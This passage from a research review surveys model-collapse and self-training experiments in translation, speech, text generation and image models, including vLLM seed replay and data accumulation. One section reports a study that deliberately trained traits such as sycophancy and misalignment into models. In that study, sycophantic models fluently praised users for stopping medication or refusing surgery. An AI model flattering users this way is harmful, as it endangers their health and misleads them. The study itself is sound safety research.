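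The gain from forward self-training also depends on how well the model already performs. With all 3.9 million real pairs, the noised version added only one point, from 28.3 to 29.3. *Enhanced back-translation for low resource neural machine translation using self-training* (2020) reports a gain of more than 10 points for a model whose initial score was below 11. Tagging the synthetic outputs made no significant difference in that experiment, which suggests that tags matter less on the output side, though this is only one experiment.

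### Translation loops over many rounds

In iterative back-translation, two models translate in opposite directions, and each produces the other's training inputs. In *Do all Roads Lead to Rome?*, Artetxe, Labaka and colleagues (2020) ran 60 rounds between English and German without any real translation pairs. Half of the translations came from sampling and half from greedy decoding. They repeated the loop with six different starting systems, which supplied a shrinking share of the translations during the first 30 rounds.

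| Starting system | German–English BLEU at start | After the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Neural, 100,000 pairs | 15.2 | 25.0 |
| Hand-written rules | 19.1 | 27.3 |
| Statistical, 100,000 pairs | 19.6 | 25.0 |
| Statistical, no pairs | 20.1 | 26.1 |
| Statistical, all pairs | 25.5 | 28.3 |
| Neural, all pairs | 32.5 | 29.6 |

The strongest system got worse while the other five improved, and its lead over the hand-written rules shrank from 13.4 points to 2.3. Strong and weak systems approached the same level, as in the error recursion with g below 1. A straight line fitted to the six results puts that level at about 29 BLEU, although only one of the six systems started above it.

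The final systems also produced more similar translations, with an average BLEU of 49.3 when measured against one another, up from 28.2 for the starting systems. The starting system still affected the result somewhat, and not only through its BLEU score. Starting from hand-written rules led to a better result than starting from either of two statistical systems with slightly higher scores, perhaps because the rules covered more vocabulary.

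Real monolingual text was the loop's only source of correction. Artetxe and colleagues chose this design to isolate the effect of the starting system, and they expect that adding real translation pairs would improve the results.

Caswell and colleagues kept real pairs in their loop and found that tags also affect later rounds. For English–Romanian, they used the improved model to build a better Romanian–English model, which then generated new training data. Unmarked back-translation gained nothing from the extra rounds, while the tagged version gained 0.7 points and the noised version 1.0. But most of the noised version's gain made up for a poor start, and tagging showed no gain when they repeated the experiment on English–German. They warn against reading too much into these small differences.

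Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Iterative Back-Translation from the Perspective of Compositional Generalization*, found that iterative back-translation corrected many of the errors in its own synthetic data. Their models translated between English questions and database queries, and the test questions combined familiar parts in unfamiliar ways. Only 16% of the synthetic queries were correct at first, but the synthetic data became steadily more accurate as training continued. Accuracy on the three test sets rose from 33% to 65%, from 6% to 58%, and from 10% to 65%.

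Part of this improvement came from constantly changing the labels. Guo and colleagues froze one of the two models at its initial, error-prone level and used it to write inputs for the other. When it translated each query once, the second model reached 20% accuracy. When slightly different versions of it translated the queries again throughout training, the second model reached 33%, even though the translations were no more accurate on average. Each query had about 49 different translations during training, so the second model saw varied mistakes instead of learning the same one repeatedly.

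This loop had favourable conditions. Every step also included training on real pairs, and the unpaired questions and queries came from the same kind of data as the test, so they contained many of the combinations the models needed to learn.

### Speech recognition

Speech recognition usually uses forward self-training, in which the model transcribes real recordings and is then trained on those transcripts. In *Self-Training for End-to-End Speech Recognition*, Kahn, Lee and Hannun (2019) trained a model on 100 hours of transcribed speech and used it to transcribe another 360 hours. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript.

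| How the model wrote the transcripts | Errors in the transcripts | Errors of the new model |
|---|---|---|
| No added transcripts | – | 14.0% |
| Greedy decoding | 14.5% | 12.3% |
| Beam search with a language model | 12.2% | 9.7% |
| The same, with safeguards against stopping early | 8.3% | 9.6% |

Beam search looks much better than greedy decoding here, but most of the improvement may come from the language model used in the search. Kahn and colleagues had trained it separately on more than 800 million words of text, and it helped the search reject transcripts that didn't read like English. It therefore added outside information to the loop, and a better language model led to a better speech recogniser. Even the greedy transcripts helped, though they had errors in about one word in seven.

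Kahn and colleagues also removed transcripts that repeated the same phrase or never finished, both common failures of such models. Discarding the least confident 10% of the remaining transcripts helped with clean recordings, but discarding more made the results worse. With noisy recordings, discarding 60% worked best.

Transcribing the same recordings with several models also helped. On each pass through the data, the new model trained on a transcript from one of them, chosen at random. With six models, this cut its errors on noisy speech by 14%. As in Guo and colleagues' experiment, the changing labels seem to have kept the model from becoming too confident in any particular mistake.

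Later speech systems continuously update the labels using a recent version of the model being trained. Berrebbi, Collobert and colleagues (2022), in *Continuous Pseudo-Labeling from the Start*, found that sampling the transcripts made this process more stable than always using the best one. Likhomanenko, Collobert and colleagues (2022), in *Continuous Soft Pseudo-Labeling in ASR*, tried soft labels, which preserve uncertainty, and found that training could still diverge, with the model giving a degenerate set of probabilities for each slice of audio.

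### Speech synthesis

How much a model is trained between relabellings can determine whether a loop improves or fails. In *Iterative Self-Learning for Expressive Text-to-Speech Synthesis*, Sanders, Henter and colleagues (2026) trained a model to read text aloud with a chosen emotion or with emphasis on chosen words. They had many recordings but few labels for emotion or emphasis. For each unlabelled recording, the model searched for the label that let it reproduce the sound most accurately, and that label was added to the training set. The synthetic labels were again part of the input, and the model was learning to produce real speech.

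The researchers compared 3, 10 and 50 epochs per round, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. They measured label quality by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and false labels. With 1% of the emphasis data labelled by people, 50 epochs per round cut F1 from about 0.45 to 0.24. In the emotion task, the 50-epoch loops ended up less accurate than the first model at every amount of real data. Ten epochs gave the most consistent results, though three sometimes did better in late rounds.

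Long training was harmful mainly because the overtrained model then generated the next set of labels. After finding the round with the most accurate labels, Sanders and colleagues trained a new model on those labels for 1,000 epochs without further relabelling. In listening tests, people preferred the new model's speech to that of a model trained on first-round labels in three of four comparisons, and the fourth was a tie.

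The loop helped only when the first model was neither too weak nor too strong. With 50 labelled recordings for emotion, the labels never improved, and with 20% of the data labelled, repeated rounds no longer helped. Speech can also sound good when the training labels are bad. In earlier work that Sanders and colleagues describe, listeners rated the sound quality of a model trained on random emphasis labels almost as highly as that of one trained on pseudo-labels, although the model trained on random labels could not control emphasis. Using real speech as the training target preserved the sound quality but not the link between label and speech.

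### Large language models that select translations

Recent work with large language models often samples several translations and chooses among them. *Ladders in Chaos* (2026) tested whether a model can do without this selection step. It repeatedly asked models, including Qwen-3-32B, to improve their own translations, without changing their weights. Quality rose clearly in the first two or three attempts, but after about five it levelled off and sometimes fell. The paper concludes that repeated revision needs a selector, since later attempts aren't reliably better than earlier ones.

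*UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes a series of translations, each meant to improve on the last, and a judge model compares them in pairs to choose a winner. The method covers 23 translation directions. It works without retraining, but a retraining loop could use translations selected this way.

*Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs* (2025) compared two ways to improve the Tower translation models. The first fine-tuned them on the best of several sampled translations, using between 400 and 2,000 examples per translation direction. The second adjusted the models' probabilities so that better translations became more probable. The second method gave much larger improvements and also made the probabilities a better guide to quality, which beam search depends on.

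For languages with few human translations, a training loop can check an output by translating it back. *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (2026) had a multilingual model translate English into languages such as Wolof and Friulian and then back, and rewarded it according to how closely the result matched the original. This training used no human translations. Models with 600 million and 1.3 billion parameters both improved consistently on a different kind of text from the training data. In the paper's examples, the outputs moved closer to human translations, although mistakes in word choice remained. The reward is only an indirect check, because an unnatural translation, or even one that leaves words in English, can still be easy to turn back into the original sentence.

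## Experiments on open-ended text with the decoding rule varied

In translation, the source sentence rules out most possible outputs, but an encyclopedia article can be continued in far more ways. The best-known demonstration of model collapse used this kind of open-ended text and generated it only with beam search. Later experiments ran similar retraining loops with other decoding rules and got very different results.

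### The 2024 experiment

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on WikiText-2, which lowered its perplexity on test articles from 115 to 34. They split the training articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64 tokens, using beam search with k = 5. The continuations made up a new dataset as large as the original, and the next model trained on it. They ran this loop for nine rounds, always with prompts from the real articles, and repeated it with five random seeds.

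When Shumailov and colleagues kept none of the original data, perplexity on the real test articles rose by 20 to 28 points. When they kept a random 10% of it at every round, the damage was minor, and the plotted perplexities stay between about 32 and 42. The runs that kept original data also trained for ten epochs instead of five, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of keeping it.

One of Shumailov and colleagues' prompts was about medieval church towers. The first model continued with more architecture, the fifth-round model produced a long list of languages, and the ninth-round model listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. To check whether repetition caused the collapse, they penalised repeated words during generation. This doubled the perplexity, because the penalty made the models produce less probable continuations, which then became training data.

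They also used the first model to score the text from later rounds. More and more of it was highly predictable, but it also contained a growing number of passages that the first model would almost never have written. Beam search alone could explain the predictable text. The improbable passages suggest that the models were also passing on errors.

The experiment can't tell us what would have happened with pure sampling, which the paper's own proofs assume.

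### Six decoding rules on two models

In *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) compared six decoding rules on the same Wikipedia dataset. They used GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and the newer SmolLM2 (360 million). Given 256 tokens of a real article, each model generated the next 256. In each of nine rounds, they trained a fresh copy of the pretrained model for one epoch on the previous model's continuations, with no real continuations mixed in.

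Beam search kept five partial outputs, top-k sampling kept 50 tokens, top-p sampling used p = 0.95, and the low-temperature runs used a temperature of 0.9. Before the loop began, both models trained on the real articles, which gave GPT-2 a perplexity of 29.3 and SmolLM2 13.4. The table shows perplexity after nine rounds, and diversity and MAUVE before and after those rounds.

| Decoding rule | GPT-2: perplexity | Diversity | MAUVE | SmolLM2: perplexity | Diversity | MAUVE |
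|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 82.7 | 1.0 → 0.7 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 90.2 | 7.0 → 3.0 | 4.3 → 1.1 |
| Beam search | 78.1 | 16.8 → 10.9 | 0.9 → 1.3 | 88.9 | 6.8 → 2.9 | 3.9 → 1.1 |
| Pure sampling | 58.6 | 94.9 → 99.8 | 90.2 → 7.2 | 14.8 | 90.8 → 91.6 | 91.3 → 83.8 |
| Top-p | 49.0 | 92.3 → 86.7 | 91.0 → 57.4 | 21.8 | 87.4 → 47.4 | 94.4 → 67.4 |
| Top-k | 48.4 | 84.6 → 70.2 | 95.2 → 70.0 | 19.0 | 82.6 → 57.4 | 95.5 → 68.4 |
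| Temperature 0.9 | 44.6 | 87.8 → 25.1 | 94.2 → 22.7 | 23.7 | 83.0 → 24.4 | 91.5 → 21.7 |

Diversity here is a score from 0 to 100 that falls as a text repeats more of its own two- to four-word phrases. Human text scores 88.8. The formula printed in the paper seems to be inverted, but the results match this definition. MAUVE values are multiplied by 100.

Greedy decoding and beam search raised perplexity far more than the random rules did, so the 2024 result comes from one of the two most damaging rules in this comparison. Both also produced extremely repetitive text before any retraining. Under both, perplexity rose quickly in the early rounds and then began to level off, as the theory predicts for rules that return one fixed answer per prompt. With the random rules, it rose at a roughly steady rate, so nine rounds aren't enough to show where it would stop. Drayson and colleagues left greedy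 decoding and beam search out of their later experiments because people rarely use them for open-ended text.

Among the random decoding rules, a temperature of 0.9 reduced diversity the most, by 71% in both models, compared with 17% and 31% for top-k. This also fits the theory, in which a low temperature sharpens the probabilities again in every round, while top-k truncates them only in the first.

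Drayson and colleagues reported no error bars, so the small gap between top-k and top-p on GPT-2 is weak evidence of a real difference. They also tested each rule at only one setting, and a tighter truncation might have produced a different ranking.

### Why token accuracy ranks the rules differently

Drayson and colleagues also measured token accuracy, the share of positions at which the model's top prediction is the actual next token. GPT-2 started at 38.7%. After nine rounds, accuracy was highest with the two rules that had the worst perplexity, beam search (35.2%) and greedy decoding (34.9%). It was 34.5% with a temperature of 0.9, 33.1% with top-k, 32.7% with top-p and 32.5% with pure sampling.

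This can happen because accuracy depends only on which token the model ranks first, while perplexity also depends on how much probability it gives the correct token. Suppose a model's top guess is right 60% of the time, and there is always one alternative. If the model gives its top guess a probability of 60%, its perplexity is 1.96. If training on greedy output raises that probability to 99% without changing the guesses, accuracy stays at 60% but perplexity rises to 6.35, because the correct token now gets a probability of only 1% in the 40% of cases where the top guess is wrong.

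Srivastava measured this kind of overconfidence in a GPT-2 loop that used top-p sampling with p = 0.8. Given human text to continue, the first model spread its predictions over the equivalent of 26 equally likely tokens. After nine rounds, that number had fallen to 2.4, and perplexity on a held-out novel had risen from 50 to 2,189.

Accuracy and perplexity agree better on SmolLM2. Pure sampling was best on both, with an accuracy of 46.8%, and greedy decoding and beam search were worst, at 44.0%. But accuracy still understates the damage from those two rules, since it fell by less than four percentage points while perplexity rose almost sevenfold.

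### Why pure sampling hurt GPT-2 more than SmolLM2

Among the random decoding rules, pure sampling gave GPT-2 the worst perplexity and SmolLM2 the best. Drayson and colleagues don't establish why, but the text the two models wrote before retraining suggests a possible cause.

GPT-2's pure samples were already more varied than human text, scoring 94.9 on diversity versus 88.8 for human text, and 24 on self-BLEU versus 43. SmolLM2's samples were much closer to human text, at 90.8 and 38. GPT-2 therefore seems to give too much probability to unlikely words. If so, its pure samples contain too many of those words, and the next model learns this excess from them and adds errors of its own.

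After nine rounds, GPT-2's samples had a self-BLEU of 7 and hardly resembled human text. Their score on a standard readability scale, which gives lower scores for longer words and sentences, had fallen from 41 to −10, compared with 50 for human text.

On this account, truncation helps GPT-2 because the words it removes are mostly noise. SmolLM2's unlikely words are more often legitimate, so removing them reduces variety and corrects few errors. This fits La Rosa's finding that truncation helped unstable models but not stable ones. The explanation is only plausible, because GPT-2 and SmolLM2 also differ in size and training data.

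When a third of the training data was human, the text from Drayson and colleagues' GPT-2 loops became more predictable under top-k to the model trained only on human data, much as it had in the beam-search experiment of Shumailov and colleagues. With pure sampling, the text became less predictable, so someone checking only for bland, predictable text would miss the damage.

Srivastava's experiments contradict the GPT-2 ranking. After nine rounds of pure sampling, GPT-2's perplexity on a held-out novel was 3.8 times its starting value. With top-p sampling, it was 22.4 times the starting value at p = 0.8, 11.6 times at 0.6 and 8.1 times at 0.4. In a related set of runs, even the mild setting of 0.95, which Drayson and colleagues used, raised perplexity almost ninefold. Srivastava then compared pure sampling with top-p sampling at 0.8 in ten settings, covering five languages and several models,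 including SmolLM2. Pure sampling raised perplexity at most 4.7-fold, while top-p sampling raised it between 2.5-fold and 48-fold.

Differences in set-up could explain this. Srivastava trained on novels, usually for two epochs per round, and kept fine-tuning the same model. Drayson and colleagues returned to the original GPT-2 weights each round, which would undo some of the overconfidence that truncation had built up. No experiment has changed these factors one at a time, so it is unclear which rule is safer for GPT-2. For SmolLM2, pure sampling did better in both studies.

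### Biased sampling in image models

Image generators also have settings that trade variety for quality. *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) describes them all with a number λ. At λ = 1 sampling is unbiased, and lower values keep samples closer to the most typical images. Lowering λ is roughly like lowering the temperature in a language model.

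They trained one kind of generator on photographs of faces and another on handwritten digits. In each round, they trained a new model from scratch, using only the previous model's images. They measured quality by precision, which is high when generated images resemble real ones, and variety by recall, which is high when generated images cover the full range of real ones.

With unbiased sampling, precision and recall both fell over five rounds. Faint cross-hatched marks on the generated faces became stronger each round, and the digits were illegible by the tenth. With biased sampling (λ = 0.7 for faces and 0.5 for digits), precision rose, but recall fell faster than without the bias. The overall measured distance from real images increased in every case. Rice University's *Breaking MAD* describes a 20-round run with biased sampling in which most digits stayed legible, but the images clustered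 around individual high-quality examples.

A Gaussian shows why the bias can protect quality. Suppose each round draws n numbers from the current bell curve with its variance multiplied by λ, then fits a new curve to them. On average, the variance after t rounds is λᵗ times the original variance σ². With λ = 0.7, 17% is left after five rounds and 3% after ten. The mean takes a random step in each round, but the steps shrink along with the variance, so its expected squared error is

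$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(\lambda + \lambda^2 + \dots + \lambda^t\right) < \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

For λ = 0.7, the error never exceeds 2.3σ²/n. Without the bias, it reaches 10σ²/n after ten rounds and keeps growing. The biased loop stays near the centre of the real data because its output soon varies too little to drift far.

In the experiment by Drayson and colleagues, GPT-2 at a temperature of 0.9 behaved somewhat like this, ending with the lowest perplexity but a severe loss of variety. SmolLM2 did not, since pure sampling best preserved both its perplexity and its variety. The comparison also fails for greedy decoding and beam search, because the most probable long text tends to be repetitive, while the most typical image of a face tends to look clean.

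### When measures of variety disagree

Whether a model loses variety when it is repeatedly retrained on its own output depends on the measure. GPT-2's pure samples became more diverse than human text by one measure, while their MAUVE score fell from 90 to 7. SmolLM2's greedy outputs each became more repetitive but less similar to one another, with self-BLEU falling from 62 to 50.

Srivastava studied this disagreement with the Rényi entropies, a family of measures that differ in how much weight they give to common words. If word i makes up a share $p_i$ of a text, the entropy of order α is

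$$H_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log_2 \sum_i p_i^{\alpha}.$$

At order 0, this only counts the different words. As the order α approaches 1, it becomes Shannon entropy. At order 2 it depends on the collision probability, and at infinite order it depends only on the share of the most common word.

Suppose a 20-word text contains "the" ten times and five other words twice each, and a later model writes 20 words using only four word types, five times each. The vocabulary has shrunk from six types to four, but the most common word's share has fallen from 50% to 25%, and the collision probability has fallen from 0.30 to 0.25. The table gives the entropies of these two texts in bits. Its last column gives the training temperature above which, in Srivastava's experiment, nine rounds of retraining raised each measure instead of lowering it.

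| Measure | First text | Second text | Turning point in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 0 (number of word types) | 2.58 | 2.00 | 1.035 |
| Order 1 (Shannon entropy) | 2.16 | 2.00 | 0.997 |
| Order 2 (collision entropy) | 1.74 | 2.00 | 0.962 |
| Infinite order (most common word) | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.927 |

Srivastava trained GPT-2 on its own continuations of passages from five novels and other books, varying only the temperature used to generate the training data and using five random seeds per setting. To measure variety, Srivastava generated text from every model with the same sampler, so any difference had to come from the models. The turning points are interpolated between the temperatures tested, but their order stayed the same with different samplers and text lengths.

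Srivastava's propositions put the turning point at exactly 1 for every order above 0, assuming unlimited data and perfect fitting. The experiment doesn't show whether the spread comes from finite samples, imperfect training or something else.

The next table gives the results for training without truncation, comparing texts of equal length from before and after the nine rounds.

| Training temperature | Change in word types | Change in collision entropy (bits) | Perplexity on a held-out novel, relative to start |
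|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | −95% | −1.50 | 11.6 times |
| 0.90 | −87% | −0.89 | 7.8 times |
| 1.00 | −43% | +0.94 | 3.8 times |
| 1.10 | +85% | +4.87 | 8.1 times |
| 1.25 | +172% | +6.62 | 45 times |
| 1.50 | +248% | +7.25 | 110 times |

Prediction worsened least at a temperature of 1, but measures of variety conflict at that setting. The size of the vocabulary loss also depends on the amount of text counted. These texts had at least 48,000 words. In the first 13,000 words, the loss was 24%, and in samples of up to 1,000 words, the retrained model used more distinct words than the original.

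Common words made up less of the text after retraining, with the share of "the" falling from 4.9% to 1.8%. The ten most common words, all function words, account for the whole fall in collision probability. When Srivastava removed the 50 most common words from the count, all four measures fell. The rise in collision entropy therefore didn't mean the models used a richer vocabulary. It may partly reflect worse grammar, though counting words can't establish that.

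More familiar measures were no better. At a temperature of 1, perplexity almost quadrupled, but the share of unique two- and three-word sequences, a measure of repeated four-word sequences, and self-BLEU each changed by less than 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1.

An apparent recovery in collision entropy can also be misleading. With top-p at 0.6, raising the training temperature from 1.00 to 1.18 reduced the loss of collision entropy from 1.49 to 1.26 bits, but perplexity rose from 11.6 to 37.3 times its starting value. An instruction-tuned Qwen model lost 59% of its word types while its collision entropy rose. Srivastava traced the rise to a repetition penalty in the model's default settings. Without the penalty, collision entropy fell as it had in other models.

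Even a mismatch between the measures isn't a reliable sign of damage, because learning a particular style can produce the same pattern. When Srivastava fine-tuned three GPT-2 models on human text, their output lost about a third of its word types while the most common word became less dominant, yet the models' perplexity improved by 40%.

Srivastava also tested how well such changes identify degraded models, using 660 sets of generated text. The score was the probability that a degraded case ranks above a healthy one. The absolute change in word types scored 0.970, but the number of rounds, which requires no text, scored 0.908. Much of the word-type measure's success may therefore come from tracking how long a loop has run.

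*SIGMA* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar conflict between two measures based on embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing the meaning of each output. One measure estimates how widely a model's outputs spread out, and the other is a cautious upper bound that allows for outputs outside the sample. In a 50-round loop that carried the weights forward, the estimate fell by 1,537 and the bound by only 2. In a loop that restarted from the base model, the estimate fell by 151 and the bound by 142. Gu and colleagues treat a gap between the two as an early sign of collapse. The bound would be a poor warning sign on its own, since it fell much further in the loop with less damage.

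Retraining can also reduce variety in one task and increase it in a related one. In *Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2025) retrained an image generator and a captioning model for ten rounds, each on its own outputs. The images became more alike about four times as fast as they did when the generator trained on real images. The captions became more varied and used a larger vocabulary, but they matched human captions less well. Hu and colleagues think the captions still named the right objects but lost fluency or grammar.

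In the most extreme case, a measure can miss almost the entire output. Srivastava retrained a Chinese model on text sampled at a temperature of 1.5. Chinese characters made up 84% of its output at first, 82% after one round, 5% after two and 0.05% after nine, as fragments of Latin-alphabet text replaced them. Only 51 of the model's 50,257 tokens contain a Chinese character when decoded alone, and the model builds most characters from several tokens. A high temperature spreads probability over the whole vocabulary, which probably made those sequences hard to complete. A variety score restricted to Chinese characters could still have been calculated, but from an average of only 145 characters per sample.

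## Experiments on seeds, restarts and retained data

Liu and Han ran the small open-weight model StableLM-2-1.6B through two three-round retraining loops with the same prompts and decoding rule. The loops differed only in the line of code that set the random seed, yet the model lost most of its variety in one and kept almost all of it in the other.

### How a replayed seed spreads phrases

A computer's random numbers come from a generator that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. Researchers often fix the seed so that others can repeat an experiment. vLLM, a popular program for running language models, uses these numbers to choose each token in a kind of race:

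1. It draws a number $q_v$ for every token v in the vocabulary, from an exponential distribution with mean 1.
2. It divides each draw by the token's probability, which gives a finishing time of $q_v/p_v$.
3. It outputs the token with the shortest time.

vLLM selects each token with exactly the probability that the model assigned to it. In the weather tree, "It" has a probability of 0.6 and "Rain" 0.4. If the random draws are 1.2 for "It" and 0.3 for "Rain", dividing each draw by the token's probability gives 2 and 0.75. vLLM outputs "Rain" because its result is lower.

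Users often send vLLM a batch of prompts with one set of sampling settings. If those settings include a seed, vLLM gives every request its own generator but starts all the generators from that seed. The random draws at any given output position are therefore the same for every request. Each output is still a valid sample, so no test of a single output can reveal the problem. But a token with a very small draw at some position will be chosen there in many unrelated texts. In 800 continuations by the original StableLM-2-1.6B, the token "in" appeared at one particular position 262 times, when about 5 would be normal.

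Retraining can amplify this coincidence. A token with probability p and draw x wins with probability

$$e^{-x(1-p)/p}.$$

This calculation uses Liu and Han's simplified model of the retraining loop, which follows one token at one position. If the token's probability p is 5% and its random draw x is 0.051, lower than 95% of draws, the token is chosen 38% of the time. Suppose training on the output moves the model's probability halfway from 5% to 38%. If every round reuses the same draws, the probability rises to 21%, 52% and 74% over three rounds. With new draws each round, the probability doesn't change on average.

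The experiment separated the effect of sharing random draws across a batch from the effect of replaying them. In each round, the model continued 4,200 openings of Wikipedia paragraphs at temperature 1 and top-p 0.95. A filter removed very short or repetitive texts, and a fresh copy of the original model was trained on 2,100 of the remaining texts. The table shows the share of four-word sequences that were unique before retraining and after three rounds.

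| StableLM-2-1.6B | Same seeds every round | New seeds every round |
|---|---|---|
| One seed for the whole batch | 0.981 → 0.152 | 0.981 → 0.955 |
| A separate seed for each request | 0.999 → 0.998 | 0.999 → 0.999 |

Variety fell rapidly only when draws were both shared and replayed. The same was true of StableLM-3B, whose variety fell to 0.05 in that case and stayed at 0.98 or above otherwise.

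The phrase "Directory Wedding Simple Instructions" appeared in 2 of 800 texts before retraining, then in 16, in 577 and finally in all 800. None of the prompts contained it. The shared draws had put it into two texts by chance, and each replay made it more common.

Seven of the eight models that Liu and Han tested lost variety quickly with a shared, replayed seed. After three rounds, between 5% and 38% of their four-word sequences were unique, compared with at least 98% when every request had its own seed. The eighth, SmolLM2-1.7B, fell only to 97% even with replay. Changing the shared seed every round slows the process but doesn't fully prevent it, since a later set of draws can happen to favour the same phrase again. In loops of eight rounds, one phrase came to appear in 15% of StableLM-3B's texts, and another in 30% of Minitron-4B's.

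The damage also persists after the seeds change. When Liu and Han took the StableLM-2-1.6B model from the third replayed round and sampled from it with separate seeds, its share of unique sequences recovered to 0.82, but the phrase that had filled every text still appeared in 46% of texts. The damage can also spread to requests that don't use the replayed seed. In a StableLM-3B loop where only 30% of requests used that seed, the share of unique sequences after five rounds was 0.20 in those requests and 0.83 in the rest.

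At a temperature of 0.7, replaying the seed made almost no difference. Both StableLM models slowly lost variety over six rounds with or without it, as the theory of repeated low-temperature sampling would predict. Liu and Han suggest that a lower temperature leaves fewer tokens of moderate probability, whose probability a small sample can raise.

### What replay does and doesn't explain

Even with separate seeds, three of the eight models became incoherent. By the third round, 93% of the texts from Granite-3.3-2B contained a long run of symbols. Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B drifted into listing words and switching between languages. Liu and Han didn't find the cause, and they used only one training recipe, so a different one might have kept these models coherent. The other five drifted slowly. After three rounds, the perplexity of their text, measured with a fixed GPT-2 Large, had risen by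 about 33% to 100%.

Some earlier reports of rapid collapse may partly reflect replayed seeds. Liu and Han examined the code and data released with *Collapse or Thrive* (Kazdan et al., 2025). The code sent vLLM batches of 64 identical empty prompts and requested 64 texts per prompt, all with the same seed. When Liu and Han ran the same kind of call with a small substitute model, it returned only 64 distinct texts, each appearing 64 times. In one released dataset from Gemma-2-27B, a much larger model than those in Liu and Han's own loops, three quarters of the 12,531 rows were texts that occurred between 54 and 60 times. The audit doesn't show how much the copies changed the paper's results.

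Replay can't explain the 2024 experiment by Shumailov and colleagues, because beam search makes no random draws. Some sampling programs also don't share draws in this way. Hugging Face's standard generation function, for example, makes one joint draw for the batch and keeps the outputs independent.

To check another study for this problem, a reader would need to know whether it gave a whole batch the same seed and whether it reused that seed in later rounds. Repeated openings in the study's output may also be a sign of a shared seed. With a shared seed, 6% to 9% of the original texts from five of the models opened with the same three words as another text, compared with at most 0.3% with separate seeds. Giving each request its own seed prevents the problem and still lets others reproduce the experiment.

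### When a trait grows from round to round

Liu and Han normally restarted from the original weights each round. When they instead carried StableLM-2-1.6B's weights forward, using separate seeds, the results barely changed. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, compared restarting with carrying weights forward in a different kind of loop. They wanted to know whether a model's attitude or habit grows stronger when it trains on its own output. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.)

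Roe and colleagues first trained models to show one of seven traits: a mystical, effusive tone they called "bliss", superstitious optimism, hopelessness, sycophancy, contempt for humanity, pessimism about Nvidia's share price, and misalignment, which they trained in using examples of reckless financial advice. Each model then generated training data for the next. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers to 12 questions per trait on a scale from 1 to 100. They counted a trait as amplified if, in the fourth round or later, its score was at least 15 points higher than that of the first model with the trait.

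In supervised training, where each new model imitates the previous one's answers, traits mostly persisted or faded. The exceptions depended on small details, such as the number of initial examples. Superstitious optimism grew when the first model had trained on 24 examples and each round used 30 or 40 new ones, but it almost disappeared by the sixth round when there were 26 initial examples. With larger datasets, bliss stayed at roughly the same level for as many as 20 rounds.

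Roe and colleagues then repeated several of the loops that had amplified a trait, changing only the random seeds. The trait grew again in 43 of 170 attempts when they kept the same first model, but in only 1 of 170 when they retrained that model too. One reason is that a retrained first model often had too little of the trait to pass on, because a few examples can greatly change its initial score. For hopelessness, going from 14 to 16 examples raised that score from about 5% to 40%.

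They also trained models on free-form documents instead of answers to questions, which is closer to training on text from the web. Only 12 of 270 such runs amplified a trait. In the clearest cases, each round used 30 documents; with 50, the trait stayed level or faded. These results are evidence against the idea that any bias in a loop will keep growing, but the datasets were tiny compared with those used to pretrain a language model.

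Amplification usually made the text worse. The most optimistic model ended up writing little except lucky emojis, and hopeless models repeated apologies. Sycophancy was a worrying exception, because the models stayed fluent while praising users for stopping medication or refusing surgery.

### Preference training and restarts

Preference training produced much more consistent amplification. Roe and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt. It makes the chosen answer $y^+$ more probable relative to the rejected answer $y^-$ by minimising

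$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right]\right).$$

Here π gives the new model's probabilities, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives those of a fixed reference model, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A larger β more strongly penalises moving away from the reference model. In each round, the chosen answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model. This imitates a company whose users always prefer the newest version.

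When each round continued from the previous model's weights, superstitious optimism and bliss rose strongly, contempt for humanity rose moderately, and misalignment rose very little. When each round restarted from the original model, the traits mostly stopped growing. With a constant learning rate and 600 examples per round, they still rose slightly, but stopped rising after the second round.

Suppose one round of training triples the odds of an optimistic answer. Three rounds can multiply those odds by 27 if the weights carry over, but if every round restarts from the original model, each new model is only one round of training away from it. Imitation doesn't push the model further from the original in this way, which may be why carrying weights forward in document training produced no amplification in Roe and colleagues' tests. Carrying them forward also made little difference in supervised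 training on hopelessness, where the trait was amplified in 16 of 30 repeated runs, compared with 20 of 30 when each round restarted.

However, restarting reset both the weights and the reference model, because the reference was always the model that began the round. A loop that carried the weights forward but kept the original model as the reference would show which of the two matters. Without that experiment, the safest reading is that resetting both together can stop the growth.

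### Keeping the old data

Another way to limit drift is to keep the earlier training data. In the linear theory, accumulation keeps the error below π²/6 times that of the first model. Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested whether neural networks also stop getting worse, by running their children's-story loops with accumulated data as well. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories, so even the original dataset was synthetic.)

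Replacement raised the loss on held-out stories, while accumulation kept it level or lowered it for every model. This was true at temperatures of 0.3 and 1, although the loss under replacement rose faster at 0.3. Accumulation also gave later models more data to train on, but this explains only part of the difference. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues made the replacement datasets just as large, the loss still rose, though more slowly. Changing how long the first model trained made no significant difference.

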